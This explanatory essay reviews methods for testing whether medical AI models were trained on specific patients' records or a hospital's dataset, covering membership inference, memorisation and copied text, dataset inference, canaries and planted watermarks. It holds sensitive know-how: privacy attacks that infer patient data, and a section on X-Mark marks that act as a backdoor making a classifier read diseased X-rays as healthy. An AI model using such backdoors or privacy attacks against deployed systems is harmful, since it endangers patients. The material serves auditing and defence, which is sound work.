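If a developer does not document whose records it used, a patient or hospital can still try to find out by testing the finished model. These tests look for memorisation, which means the model has retained details specific to individual training records, beyond the general patterns the developer wanted it to learn.

*An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues, 2025) uses tuberculosis to illustrate the difference between generalization and memorization. A model should raise the possibility of tuberculosis for a 36-year-old with weight loss and a cough, but not for a 36-year-old with only high blood pressure and knee pain just because that patient had tuberculosis in the training data.

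Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Memorisation bias in medical AI*, define memorisation more exactly, as the change in a model's prediction for a record when the training data includes that record. Some memorisation may be unavoidable, because models seem to need it to do well on rare cases. If only one patient in the training data has a certain disease, the model can learn about the disease only from that patient.

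### How membership inference works

*Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) introduced membership inference for machine learning models. The attack needs only a model's outputs. The researchers trained a second model to tell from those outputs whether a record was used in training, and tested it on classifiers built with commercial services from Google and Amazon. One of their datasets held hospital discharge records.

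The simplest score for such a test is the model's error on the record. Training lowers the error on training records, so a low error is some evidence that the developer used the record. But the error can also be low because the record is easy. Any competent model will read a normal chest X-ray correctly, even one it wasn't trained on. When Carlini and colleagues tried this score on an image classifier, it correctly identified whether an image was in the training data 60% of the time. Among the 1% of images with the lowest error, where the test should have been most reliable, it was right only 48% of the time, which is worse than chance.

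The test classed the 1% of images with the highest error as unused in training, and it was right about all of them. A large error can therefore be good evidence that a developer did not use a record, at least for a classifier that gets nearly all its training images right. This evidence is weaker for large clinical models, which usually fit their training data less closely.

Carlini and colleagues' own method, the likelihood ratio attack or LiRA, compares the model's behaviour on a record with what would be normal for that particular record. An auditor would use it like this:

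1. Get the probability *p* that the model gives to the correct answer for the record, such as the diagnosis in the X-ray report, and convert it to a score, φ = log(p / (1 − p)). The conversion spreads out probabilities near 0 and 1, so that the scores roughly follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve.
2. Train a set of reference models on similar data, half of them with the record and half without it.
3. Calculate the record's score under every reference model, and take the mean μ and variance σ² of each half.
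4. Calculate the likelihood ratio Λ, which says how much better the observed score fits the models trained with the record than the models trained without it.
5. Flag the record if Λ is above a cut-off. For a false positive rate of 0.1%, run the test on 10,000 held-out records and put the cut-off where only ten of them exceed it.

The ratio in the fourth step is

Λ = N(φ; μ_with, σ²_with) / N(φ; μ_without, σ²_without)

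where N(φ; μ, σ²) is the height at φ of a normal curve with that mean and variance.

Suppose a model gives a probability of 98% to the correct reading of an X-ray, which is a score of 3.9. If reference models trained with the X-ray average 4 and those trained without it average 2, both with a variance of 1, then Λ is about 6, meaning the score is about six times as likely if the developer used the X-ray. If the X-ray is easy and the models trained without it also average 4, then Λ is 1, and the 98% is not evidence either way.

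By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no test catches more training records than a likelihood-ratio test with the same false positive rate. LiRA only approximates that test, because it uses a single score in place of the whole model. Still, at a false positive rate of 0.1%, it caught 8.4% of the images used to train one classifier, compared with 0.3% for the method of Shokri and colleagues. On a small language model, it caught 1.4% of the training sentences.

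*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) reports that LiRA is still widely regarded as the best test at very low false positive rates for someone who can see only a model's outputs, and that tests that also use the weights do little better. It also reports that LiRA's success depends strongly on the ratio of a model's error on new data to its error on training data. A developer could give an auditor that ratio without revealing any record.

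Training the reference models takes most of the computation. Carlini and colleagues trained 256 for most of their experiments, though the smaller image classifiers took only about six minutes each. The same models can be used to test every record if each model is trained on a random half of the data. A version that takes less computation uses only models trained without the record and measures how often they score as high as the model under test, which would be about 3% of the time in the X-ray example. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, this version caught at most a fifth fewer of the records used in training than the full test did. It also lets an auditor train the reference models before knowing which records are in dispute.

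### Predictable patients

Many clinical foundation models learn from coded histories instead of text. The developer turns each patient's diagnoses, drugs, test results and admissions into a sequence of tokens, such as diagnosis codes, and trains the model to predict the next token. An auditor can give the model the start of a patient's history and see whether it correctly predicts the rest. But illness is predictable enough that a model trained without a particular diabetic patient's record will still predict blood sugar tests and the usual drugs, and will often be right.

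Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025) ran six tests on EHRMamba2, a model of this kind. They chose it partly because it was trained on MIMIC-IV, so they could know which patients were in the training data. For the membership test, they averaged the log probabilities of the tokens in each history that the model had rated least likely. Across 10,000 records from the training and test groups, the training patients scored slightly higher, but the difference was not statistically significant.

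Another of their tests measured how well the model predicted sensitive diagnoses after the researchers had removed every code directly related to them. Its accuracy depended on how much of the patient's history they supplied:

| Diagnosis group | AUROC with only basic details such as age | AUROC with the first 50 codes of the history |
|---|---|---|
| Infectious disease | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Substance abuse | 0.62 | 0.75 |
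| Mental health | 0.60 | 0.72 |

The model's better predictions with 50 codes than with none could be leakage, but a doctor would also do better with more codes. One history included a very low count of a type of immune cell, and the model predicted HIV in more than 30% of its continuations, a medically sound inference. Another described a 48-year-old with a history of falls who had gone to the emergency department and left soon afterwards. The model predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of continuations. The researchers flagged this case because they saw no relevant clue in the history, although a doctor might also think of alcohol after several falls.

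To separate the two explanations, they changed the patient's age and ran the prompt again. If the prediction stays the same, it probably reflects a general pattern. In the two cases they show, hepatitis C and alcohol abuse, it stayed the same at similar ages. A changed prediction would be harder to interpret, because age and rare diagnoses are medical evidence as well as personal details, so a good model should sometimes change its prediction when either changes.

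In *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026) tested for memorisation by comparing training patients with held-out ones and by planting data that medical knowledge cannot predict. They trained a model on the histories of 228,508 patients in MIMIC-IV, then gave it up to 400 tokens of a history and had it fill in the next 100. The model did better with more context on both groups of patients. With long contexts it did better on training patients than on held-out ones, but only by 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points.

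One study compared 300 training patients with 300 held-out patients, all diagnosed with depression. The model received just enough of each history to single out that patient, then generated 20 continuations for each. In the best version of the model, depression appeared in 16.4% of the continuations for training patients and 16.8% of those for held-out patients. The test could have missed some memorisation because the prompts were deliberately short, and in about a third of the histories depression first appeared too late for the model to reach it.

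Their planted item was a canary, an artificial random item that a researcher puts in training data to measure whether a model retains it. They trained a second model on the same histories, but at the end of each one they added a label, A or B, chosen at random. For each patient they then calculated

π = 1 / (1 + e^−(z_own − z_other))

μ = 2π − 1

where z_own and z_other are the raw scores that the model gives to the patient's own label and to the other one. If μ is 0, the model has no preference. If it is close to 1, the model strongly favours the right label.

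Attempts to recover the label reached an AUROC of 0.549 for training patients and 0.500 for held-out patients. As a check on the method, the same test was run on a model overtrained on only 1,000 patients, and the AUROC was 1.000. The method therefore detects strong memorisation where it exists, and the full-sized model shows only a trace of it.

The trace a patient's record leaves in the model is too weak to identify anyone. The full-sized model assigned a probability above 55% to one of the two labels for 52,840 training patients, and that label was correct for about 58% of them. It assigned a probability above 75% to a label for only two patients, and that label was correct for one of them.

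### What an AUROC of 0.55 is worth

Suppose a membership test on a clinical model had an AUROC of 0.55. Stibbe and colleagues reported a similar figure, but theirs measures how well a model recovers a planted label. A membership test on the same model could do better or worse.

Assume that the scores of used and unused records follow normal curves of equal width. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is then

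d = √2 × Φ⁻¹(0.55) ≈ 0.18

where Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a position on the standard normal curve. To flag only 1% of unused records, the auditor must put the cut-off 2.33 standard deviations above their average. That is 2.15 standard deviations above the average for used records, and only about 1.6% of them exceed it.

How much a flag should change anyone's mind depends on this true positive rate divided by the false positive rate, and on how likely it already seemed that the developer had used the record:

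odds after the flag = odds before × (true positive rate / false positive rate)

With rates of 1.6% and 1%, a flag multiplies the odds by about 1.6. If other evidence had made it a toss-up whether the developer used the record, a flag raises the probability from 50% to about 61%. If the probability was 1%, it rises to about 1.6%. For comparison, here are the same sums for LiRA under the favourable conditions that Carlini and colleagues arranged:

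| Test | False positive rate | Share of used records caught | Probability after a flag, starting from 50% | Starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative clinical test, AUROC 0.55 | 1% | 1.6% | 61% | 1.6% |
| LiRA, small language model | 0.1% | 1.4% | 93% | 12% |
| LiRA, image classifier | 0.1% | 8.4% | 99% | 46% |

If a hospital ran the illustrative test on 10,000 records, 100 of which the developer had used in training, the test would flag one or two of those 100 and 99 of the other 9,900.

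### Copied text

Language models trained on clinical notes can give much stronger evidence, because they sometimes reproduce long passages. In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a version of Meta's Llama 3 on 10,000 inpatient records from Yale New Haven Health to suggest diagnoses, deliberately leaving the patients' identifiers in. They then gave the model part of each record and checked whether its continuation contained a run of 30 or 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) that exactly matched text in the rest of the record.

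| Length of the passage supplied | Length of the match | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 30 tokens | 0.00% | 2.29% |
| 500 tokens | 30 tokens | 7.24% | 28.17% |
| 500 tokens | 50 tokens | 1.63% | 5.47% |

Before it was fine-tuned on the Yale records, the model still matched 50 tokens in a row in 1.63% of cases when given a long passage. Hospital notes contain and repeat so much standard wording that a long match alone doesn't prove a developer used a record. When given only 50 tokens, the same model produced no such matches, so a match from a prompt that short is much stronger evidence.

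Across the 10,000 outputs, the fine-tuned model reproduced 3,192 identifiers: 2,212 dates or ages, 901 names and 79 locations. The researchers checked each one against the original notes. Some are still weak evidence about a particular patient, because an age can match by chance and a doctor's name may appear in hundreds of notes. The researchers also read 200 outputs by hand and found 30 identifiers that the detection software had missed, along with 98 other sensitive details, such as a history of substance use or a death in the family.

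Larger models retained more of their training text. After training on clinical guidelines, a model with 7 billion parameters reproduced 30-token runs in 10% of cases and one with 70 billion in 22%. Stibbe and colleagues' model has about 50 million parameters, so their results may understate what a large commercial model retains. In one test, up to 87% of the passages a model had memorised in its first round of medical training remained after fine-tuning, so a vendor's adapted product may contain traces of the original developer's data.

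In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) prompted a medical language model with routine details that a receptionist or relative might know: the patient's name and date of birth, the date of the visit, the doctor's name and the location of the practice. From these details, the model reproduced text from other points in the patient's history and predicted sensitive diagnoses, with an AUROC of 0.91 for abortion and 0.82 for HIV.

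### Copied scans

Models that generate medical images can also reproduce their training data. *Auditing Patient Privacy in Medical Generative Models* (Scardace, Guarnera and colleagues, 2026) describes a large study by Dar and colleagues (2026) that identified more than 37% of patient records as memorised and found that nearly 70% of the generated images were copies of a patient's scan. Such copies are dangerous because the folds of the brain differ from person to person, so a copied brain scan could identify the patient.

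Copies of training scans are hard to find among a model's generated images. A generated scan may be slightly rotated, brighter or noisier than the original, so comparing the two pixel by pixel fails. General image-matching software tolerates these changes but overlooks small differences in anatomy, so it confuses one patient's brain with another's. Scardace and colleagues built DeepSSIM++, which is trained to approximate a standard measure of structural similarity while ignoring changes in position and brightness. On brain MRI, it beat the best existing tools by an average of 33 percentage points on a score that counts both missed copies and false alarms, and by 46 points when the images were shifted or distorted.

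A hospital that has shared scans could use such a tool itself, because it holds the originals. But it would need to generate many images, and finding no copies would prove little about whether the scans were used in training.

### Diagnostic models and returning patients

Most AI devices on the market produce a diagnosis or a risk score, so their output contains no text or image that could have been copied from the training data. Knolle and colleagues measured memorisation in such models using four datasets of heart tracings, chest X-rays and emergency department records. For each dataset, they trained 200 models, each on a random half of the patients, so that each patient was in the training data of about half the models. They then tested whether the models trained with a patient's data gave significantly different predictions for that patient from the models trained without it.

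In the emergency department data, the results depended heavily on the type of model. Predictions differed for 94% of the training records with random forests, which combine many decision trees, compared with 3.6% for a neural network and 0.8% for logistic regression, a simple statistical formula. When the researchers split the models into two groups at random, they found no significant differences.

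In practice, an auditor could not detect 94% of records. A statistical test that compares two groups of 100 models can pick up tiny average differences, but an auditor has only one model to examine. Random forests are common in clinical prediction, though, and an auditor who finds that a vendor used one has a better chance of detecting a record than with most neural networks.

The researchers also found that a patient's old records can affect the model's predictions about new ones. This effect was rarer, appearing in 2.25% of later records for the random forests, but in the heart tracings it could last more than 25 years. If a model was trained on someone's healthy tracings and that person later has a heart attack, the model may give the heart attack a lower probability than it would for a patient whose records it was not trained on. In simulations, the models were significantly worse at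 detecting new conditions in patients whose earlier records they had been trained on.

A hospital therefore has a medical reason, as well as a legal one, to know which of its patients' records were used to train a model.

### Near-duplicate records

Rezaei and Liu warned that tests flag unused records that resemble used ones, and this problem is severe for text. In *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a language model on news articles, many of which exist in slightly different versions because several outlets carry the same agency story. They set LiRA's cut-off for a false positive rate of 1%. When an article was not in the training data but another version of it was, the test wrongly flagged the article 99.7% of the time. For articles with no other version, the test worked roughly as intended.

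They describe four situations, which apply equally to a patient's note:

| | No similar note in the training data | A similar note in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| **The note itself is absent** | Low score; the test rightly clears the developer | High score; the test wrongly accuses the developer |
| **The note itself is present** | High score; the test is right | High score; the test is right, but the similar note alone might have triggered it |

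Standard tests compare only the two situations in the left-hand column. An auditor can try to allow for similar notes by raising the cut-off. In the news experiment, this reduced false accusations from 88% to 5%, but the test then missed every article used in training that had no other version. Removing near-duplicates before training did not solve the problem either, because articles just under the similarity limit still caused false flags.

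Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) help to explain this in *The mosaic memory of large language models*. They found that a slightly altered copy of a passage can add up to 0.8 times as much to memorisation as an exact copy, and that models retain wording much more than meaning. Consistent with this, false flags fell to 10% when Liu and colleagues replaced the other versions with paraphrases.

Neither team used medical data, but clinical notes probably have the same problem, since doctors copy yesterday's note into today's and radiologists use a template for normal scans. A test may flag a record because the training data contains a similar note. If that note is about the same patient, the developer did use the patient's data, though not the record being tested. That may be enough for a patient who opted out altogether, but not for one who agreed to share one admission and not another. If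 the note is about a different patient and both doctors used the same template, the result shows only that the model was trained on text from that template.

In classifiers, such as software that reads X-rays, similar records in the training data can make it impossible to tell whether the exact record was also used. In Liu and colleagues' image experiments, the AUROC for detecting the exact image was 0.52, where 0.5 is chance, even when the auditor had allowed for the similar images. They advise auditors who cannot rule out near-duplicates to give no verdict on the exact record. The test does reliably detect that a model learned from something very similar, so an auditor can still report that and ask the developer for documents showing whether the exact record was used.

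### The missing comparison

As Zhang and colleagues argue, only retraining can reveal a test's actual false positive rate, and outsiders have neither the training data nor the money to retrain a large commercial model.

For comparison, auditors often use records from after the developer stopped collecting data, because the developer cannot have trained on them. But a record from 2026 may mention drugs and codes that did not exist in 2019, and the model may do worse on it for that reason alone. The older records can then look memorised by comparison.

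An existing model that supposedly did not use the data may also be a poor baseline. Li and colleagues compared a medical model with Llama 2, the general model it was built on, and both reproduced 30-token runs from medical abstracts about 0.5% of the time. The researchers suspect that Meta had already trained Llama 2 on the abstracts, which could explain why the medical training appeared to add nothing. Meta has not published enough about its data to show whether they are right.

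Training reference models to test for a patient's record is more practical when the model is small and its developer cooperates. Knolle and colleagues trained 200 models for each dataset, and a regulator could ask the maker of a heart-tracing device to do something similar for a few disputed patients. This becomes impractical with large models. Stibbe and colleagues trained their model for four days, so training 256 reference models would take almost three years on the same hardware.

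### When a test on one patient does work

Zhang and colleagues accept some kinds of evidence, and canaries are the cleanest. Suppose a hospital adds a string of random digits to a patient's record before sharing it, and keeps a note of the string. Later, the auditor measures how strongly the model favours the real string over alternatives that the hospital could equally well have chosen, and ranks them all. If the developer did not use the record, the real string is no more likely to come near the top than any other. For a test that flags the record when the real string is among the top *k* of *N* candidates,

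false positive rate ≤ k / N

If an auditor makes an accusation only when the real string ranks first out of 10,000, the chance of a false accusation is at most one in 10,000. The auditor needs no reference models or held-out patients, but the string must be truly random and must not affect anything else in the training data.

The formula also shows why Stibbe and colleagues' labels could never prove anything about one patient. With only two labels, a model that had not learned from the patient's record would still favour the right one half the time. The labels become informative only when pooled over many patients, which tests a dataset rather than one record. A longer string solves this, but the developer's cleaning software may delete a meaningless number, and a large model may not retain a string that appeared in only one record. The test would then rarely give a false positive, but it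 would also rarely detect a record that was used.

The other kind of evidence that can work for one patient is text from the patient's record that the model reproduces. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the copied text should be long, perhaps 50 tokens, and unusual in content, and that the prompt should be short so that the model can't just be repeating what the auditor typed. Li and colleagues' figures support all of this, especially the short prompt. An auditor should also run the same prompt on similar models that did not use the hospital's data, because Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) warn that language models sometimes reproduce a text word for word even though it was never in their training data.

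Apart from canaries and copies, tests are most likely to detect a patient's record with small datasets and overtrained models. Fine-tuning a model for too long on a thousand discharge summaries creates conditions much like those in Stibbe and colleagues' 1,000-patient check. Unusual patients are also easier to detect than typical ones, because including an unusual record in training changes the model's behaviour on that record more. These are often the patients whom detection would harm most.

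### What a positive test reveals

If a company trained a model only on records from an HIV clinic, confirming that someone's record was in the training data reveals that the person has HIV, or at least that a doctor suspected it. Membership in the training data can therefore be sensitive even when the model never outputs any text from the record.

In their 2026 paper, Tonekaboni and colleagues propose judging such risks on two axes. One is the information that someone must already have about a patient to cause the leak. It ranges from nothing at all to personal information that can be linked to the patient, such as a list of medicines or a social media post. The other is what the model reveals. That may be linkable information, such as a scan without a name, or information that identifies the patient directly. The risk is highest when a leak reveals a great deal and needs little or nothing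 to start it. Applied to the cases described so far, the two axes give roughly this:

| Leak | What someone must already have | What the model reveals |
|---|---|---|
| An image generator returns a near-copy of a training scan after a general request | Nothing about the patient | A scan without a name |
| A note-writing model inserts another patient's name and telephone number | Nothing about that patient | The patient's identity |
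| A language model completes a patient's history, as in the tests by Ronaghi and colleagues | Name, date of birth and details of one visit | Text from other visits and sensitive diagnoses |
| A membership test succeeds | Usually most or all of the record | That the record was in the training data, and whatever that implies |

These positions can change. A scan without a name becomes more dangerous if someone learns that all the developer's scans came from one hospital's tumour clinic. Tonekaboni and colleagues point out that the law does not make such distinctions well, because once leaked information falls into a protected category, the law may treat a leak that anyone could cause similarly to one that requires having half the patient's medical record.

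The framework measures the risk to patients, whereas an auditor wants to know whether a record was used in training. Membership inference requires the whole record, which makes it a poor way for a stranger to learn about a patient, but a hospital testing whether a vendor used its patients' records already has them. A low privacy risk also doesn't mean that the developer had permission to use the records, and misuse will be hardest to detect in a model that reveals nothing about any patient.

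A positive result creates new health information about a named person. This matters little if the hospital that treated the patient runs the test, because it already knows the diagnosis. If an outside auditor runs it, the safest course is to give individual results only to the hospital or the patient, and to tell everyone else how many records the test flagged and its false positive rate.

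## Can tests on a model show that a hospital's dataset was used in training?

A hospital that suspects misuse has an advantage over a single patient because it can test thousands of records. A score that is almost no evidence about one record can be strong evidence when the hospital averages it over a whole dataset.

This approach is called dataset inference. Maini, Yaghini and Papernot (2021) developed it in *Dataset Inference* to help companies prove that someone had copied their models. Any copy keeps some knowledge from the original training data, which the owner has and can test with. Maini and colleagues also suggested using the method to check whether a developer had used a sensitive dataset for a purpose other than the one stated at collection, which is much closer to a provenance audit.

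### Comparing two averages

The auditor scores every record in the suspect dataset, which is the one the developer may have used. The score could be the model's confidence in the right answer, for example. The auditor scores a comparison set of held-out records in the same way, then divides the gap between the two averages by the amount that the gap would vary by chance:

t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

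where m is the average score, s² the variance and n the number of records, with 1 for the suspect set and 2 for the held-out set.

The test starts by assuming that the developer did not use the dataset, so any gap is due to chance. The p-value is the probability of a t at least this large if that assumption is true. If the p-value is below a limit the auditor fixed in advance, such as 0.1%, the auditor concludes that the developer used the dataset. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, because training on the dataset may have changed the model too little for the test to detect.

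Maini and colleagues scored each image by how far they could alter it before the classifier changed its answer. Training images usually tolerate more alteration, because training moves the classifier's boundaries away from them. On standard image collections, the researchers reached more than 99% confidence with only 50 training images. They also proved, for a simple classifier, that the accuracy of a test on a single record approaches chance as the training set grows, while the success of a test that pools records does not depend on the training set's size.

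### How many records does it take?

Take again a score with an AUROC of 0.55, which means a gap of about 0.18 standard deviations between the averages of used and unused records. With *n* records in each group, chance alone moves the observed gap by about √(2/n) standard deviations. For a false positive rate of 0.1%, the cut-off has to be 3.09 times that amount. For the test to succeed 90% of the time when the developer did use the records (its power), the true gap *d* has to be another 1.28 times that amount above the cut-off:

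d = (3.09 + 1.28) × √(2/n)

n = 2 × (3.09 + 1.28)² / d² = 2 × 19.1 / 0.0316 ≈ 1,210

The hospital needs about 1,210 records in each group. A positive result is then 900 times as likely if the developer used the dataset as if it did not. If the probability of misuse was 1% beforehand, a positive result raises it to about 90%. Flagging a single record with the same score would raise it only to 1.6%.

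That calculation is optimistic because it assumes that the developer used every record in the suspect set. If the developer used half of them, the gap halves and the hospital needs four times as many records, about 4,800 in each group. If the developer used a tenth, the hospital needs about 121,000 in each group.

It also assumes that the records are independent, which medical records rarely are. Five X-rays of the same patient look alike and tend to get similar scores, so they count for less than X-rays of five different people. The usual correction multiplies the number of records by

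1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where *m* is the number of records per patient and ρ is the correlation between their scores. With five X-rays each and a correlation of 0.5, the hospital needs three times as many, about 3,600 X-rays in each group. The effect is larger for scans that come in slices. In *Frequency-Calibrated Membership Inference Attacks on Medical Image Diffusion Models* (2025), researchers drew 37,000 training images from only 740 brain scans. If slices from one scan had a correlation of 0.5, those images would be worth about 1,450 independent ones. An auditor who ignores this gets a p-value that is far too small.

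### Results so far

Proboszcz, Korszun and colleagues (2025), in *Membership and Dataset Inference Attacks on Large Audio Generative Models*, tested four models that generate music and other sounds. They counted how many samples, along with an equal number of held-out ones, they needed to reach an average p-value of 1% or less.

| Model | Best AUROC for a single sample | Samples needed for the pooled test |
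|---|---|---|
| AudioGen | 0.55 | 900 |
| AudioLDM2 | 0.55 | 300 |
| FIGARO | 0.52 | 300 |
| TANGO | 0.71 | 20 |

For three of the four models, a test on one sample was barely better than chance, but pooling a few hundred samples was enough to detect the training dataset. The fourth, TANGO, was trained on only 46,000 clips, and the researchers think this small training set explains its stronger signal. The single-sample AUROC only roughly predicts how many samples are needed, because the pooled test combines several scores. The researchers also had ideal comparison sets, since they took the training and non-training samples from the same collections.

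Text models give similar results. *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) reports that 1,000 texts were enough to tell the training data of a 12-billion-parameter language model from held-out data, with p-values always below 0.1. A hospital would need a much stricter threshold, because at 0.1 it would wrongly accuse one innocent developer in ten.

Tables are closer to most clinical data. In *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models*, Wahdany, Cresswell and colleagues (2026) tested four models that read a table of labelled rows and predict the labels of new ones. They altered the inputs in 20 ways and recorded how the predictions changed. One alteration was to give the model copies of the rows being checked, with the wrong labels. A model trained on the original table may still predict the right labels, whereas any other model will probably repeat the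 wrong ones.

The results depended heavily on what the auditor knew. An auditor inside the company, who knows which other tables the developer used, could tell used tables from unused ones with an AUROC of up to 0.99. An outsider who had only tables known to be unused got an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.65 on the four models. A hospital is normally in the outsider's position, and even 0.65 is too weak to support an accusation. Each score already describes a whole dataset, so the hospital can't strengthen the result by averaging over thousands of records.

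The evidence from medical models is more limited. Huang, Li and Li (2021), in *EMA*, trained a classifier on 4,000 chest X-rays, then tested whether sets of 800 had been used in training. Their method correctly identified all five sets that had been used and both that had not, one from the same collection and one of children's X-rays. The earlier method from *Have you forgotten?* (2020) got all seven wrong. The signal was weaker than for images of handwritten digits, possibly because the classifier chose only between pneumonia and normal, which gives an auditor less information than a choice between ten digits.

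*EMA* also reverses the burden of proof by assuming that the developer used the records and looking for evidence that it didn't. A test with too little data will therefore return "used." This design suits a developer who wants to show that it has removed some data, but a hospital should not base an accusation on a "used" result.

Tonekaboni and colleagues ran a membership test on a model of whole patient histories, using 10,000 MIMIC-IV records. The test amounts to a small dataset inference, and it found no significant difference between members and non-members. With two groups of 5,000 independent records, a membership score with an AUROC of 0.55 would almost certainly have produced a significant difference, so any trace of membership in that model was probably weaker than that.

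### When the comparison set doesn't match

Dataset inference shows that a model's scores differ between two sets of records, but training on one of them is only one possible reason. If a hospital compares X-rays it shared in 2019 with X-rays from 2025, taken on a new scanner, the scores may differ even for a model trained on neither set.

Testing more records makes a false accusation more likely. Suppose the new scanner shifts the scores by 0.05 standard deviations, less than a third of the signal in the example above. With 10,000 records in each group, the expected p-value is about 0.0002, and the hospital would confidently accuse a developer that had not used its data.

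*Privacy Attacks on Image AutoRegressive Models* (2025) warns that a mismatch between the training and unused sets leads to false positives. Medical studies don't always avoid this problem. In the 2025 study of medical image models, the brain scans in the training group came from 16 institutions, while those in the unused group all came from one other institution. A test could therefore have separated the two groups partly by differences between institutions.

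Wahdany and colleagues measured the size of the problem by running their procedure on a "blind" model, developed without any of the tables in question. The inside auditor scored 0.99 on one model, and the corresponding score on the blind model was 0.69. Part of the apparent success therefore came from differences between the tables. A hospital can run the same check with a model finished before the hospital shared any data. If the test indicates that this model was also trained on the hospital's data, the comparison set is bad. Passing the check is reassuring but doesn't prove the comparison is fair, because another model may respond differently to data from the same scanner.

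A developer may also have trained on similar records from somewhere else. Szyller, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Dataset Inference*, showed that the original dataset inference method can wrongly flag a developer whose data comes from the same kind of source as the owner's but does not overlap with it. In their mathematical model of a simple classifier, the false positive rate was still 31% after the owner had revealed 10,000 records. In medicine, such a developer might have trained on records from a neighbouring hospital that uses the same scanners and report templates.

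A hospital can prevent most of these errors by choosing the held-out patients at random before it shares anything. Scanners, templates and years then affect both groups alike, and so does any training on a neighbour's records. The hospital can also calculate the p-value without assuming anything about how the scores are distributed, by having a computer repeat the random draw thousands of times on the same patients and counting how often the gap between the groups' scores is at least as large as the real one. If the developer never used the data, the model does not depend on the draw, so the real division is no more likely than any other to produce a large gap. The hospital must choose its scoring method without looking at which patients it shared, or it could tune the score to the groups.

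Random selection also avoids the objection by Zhang and colleagues that nobody can measure a false positive rate without retraining the model. Retraining is unnecessary because the randomness comes from the hospital's draw.

Many hospitals have already shared all the records they had, keeping none back for comparison. Patients who opted out are a poor comparison group because they tend to differ from those who stay in, and testing their records may go against the wishes they expressed. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) proposes making artificial comparison records instead.

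Łapacz, Pawlak and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset Usage Inference without Shadow Models or Held-out Data*, estimated what share of a dataset a developer had used in training. They had an image generator redraw each suspect image and treated the new versions as images not used in training. They also passed the originals through part of the same generator, so that both groups had its typical flaws. On one large image model, the estimated share was off by about six percentage points on average. Errors were smallest with real held-out images.

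The experiments on this method did not include a developer who had used none of the dataset, so an estimate of 8% is not evidence of use. With chest X-rays, a generator that redraws the image may also change the anatomy, and the test would then compare real X-rays with images of slightly impossible anatomy.

### Marks planted before sharing

A hospital can also change its data slightly before sharing it, so that a model trained on the data carries a trace that the hospital chose. Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2020), in *Radioactive data*, named their version after the radioactive tracers that doctors inject to follow a substance through the body.

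An image classifier turns each picture into several hundred numbers, called features, and applies a set of weights to them for each category. The researchers chose a random direction in the space of features for each category. They adjusted the pixels of some training images, too slightly for anyone to see, so that the images' features moved in the chosen direction. Training on these images shifts the category's weights toward that direction. To test whether a model was trained on them, the researchers measured how closely its weights aligned with the secret direction.

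As with a canary, the test is valid because the direction is chosen at random. The weights of a model trained without the marked images are no more likely to point in that direction than in any other. The distribution of their alignment with it is known exactly, with a mean of zero and a variance of 1 divided by the number of features. With 512 features, an alignment above about 0.14 would happen by chance roughly once in 1,000 tries. The calculation works however the developer trained the model, and it doesn't need a comparison group of patients.

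In one study, researchers marked 1% of the images in a standard collection of 1.3 million and could detect the mark in a model trained on the collection, with a p-value below 0.0001. The marking barely changed the model's accuracy. Two models trained without marked images gave p-values of 0.15 and 0.51, as expected.

This test needs the model's weights. With access only to the model's output scores, detection required marking about 20% of the training images. The 1% and 20% figures are shares of the developer's entire training set, so a hospital that supplied 2% of the images would have to mark half of its own to reach 1% and could not reach 20%.

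In text, the mark can be a random choice of words or an invented string. Zhang and colleagues describe a watermark that uses a secret random number to split the vocabulary into two lists, with the writer slightly favouring words from one of them. Researchers have detected such watermarks in models when only 5% of the training text carried them.

Even a very simple random mark can show that a dataset was used in training if enough patients have it. Stibbe and colleagues' random A or B labels proved nothing about any one patient, but when the model clearly favored one label, that label was correct about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. At that rate, a test on about 740 such patients would have 90% power at a 0.1% false positive rate. The model clearly favored a label for about a quarter of patients, so a hospital would have to label roughly 3,200.

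### Altering medical data

Kulkarni, Guo and Huang (2026), in *X-Mark*, tried a different kind of mark on CheXpert, a public collection of 224,316 chest X-rays. They added the mark to some of the X-rays labelled "No Finding," so that a model trained on the collection would learn to associate it with a healthy chest. To test a model, they put the mark on 100 X-rays without that label and checked whether the model's predicted probability of "No Finding" rose.

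The measured value rose by an average of 0.84 in a model trained on the marked collection (p ≈ 10⁻⁵³), but it also rose by 0.26 in a model trained without any marks. The test cleared the second model (p = 0.41) only because the researchers had decided to ignore any rise up to 0.25. Without that allowance, the test would have wrongly indicated that the developer had used the collection. The researchers think the marks resemble features that X-ray classifiers learn anyway. They had trained a program to design marks that would mislead a classifier. These marks therefore lacked the guarantee that randomly drawn marks have, which is that classifiers trained without them will not respond to them.

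Marks like these are also dangerous. The researchers trained the model to read a marked X-ray of a sick patient as healthy, and it did so every time. If a company sold that model, anyone who could reproduce the mark could hide a disease from it. This would endanger patients at hospitals that bought the product, who had nothing to do with the dispute over the data. Radioactive marks are safer in this respect because they don't rely on the model giving wrong answers.

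Even marks that look harmless affect honest users of the data. *X-Mark* concentrates its changes in the chest, where radiologists look for disease, and a competing method produced anatomically improbable structures. A researcher measuring small shadows in the lungs would also measure the alterations. In clinical notes, an invented sentence may be mistaken for a record of a real allergy or diagnosis, and invented patients would distort the count of a rare disease.

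Hospitals should mark only the copies they send out, never the records doctors use for care. They should tell recipients that the data contains marks, and keep a list of the altered records so that a researcher with a good reason can get clean ones. Marks are safest in places without clinical meaning, such as an arbitrary code, but a developer's cleaning software is more likely to delete them there. A developer who looks for marks may also find them. Sablayrolles and colleagues expected that a careful analysis of the features would reveal theirs.

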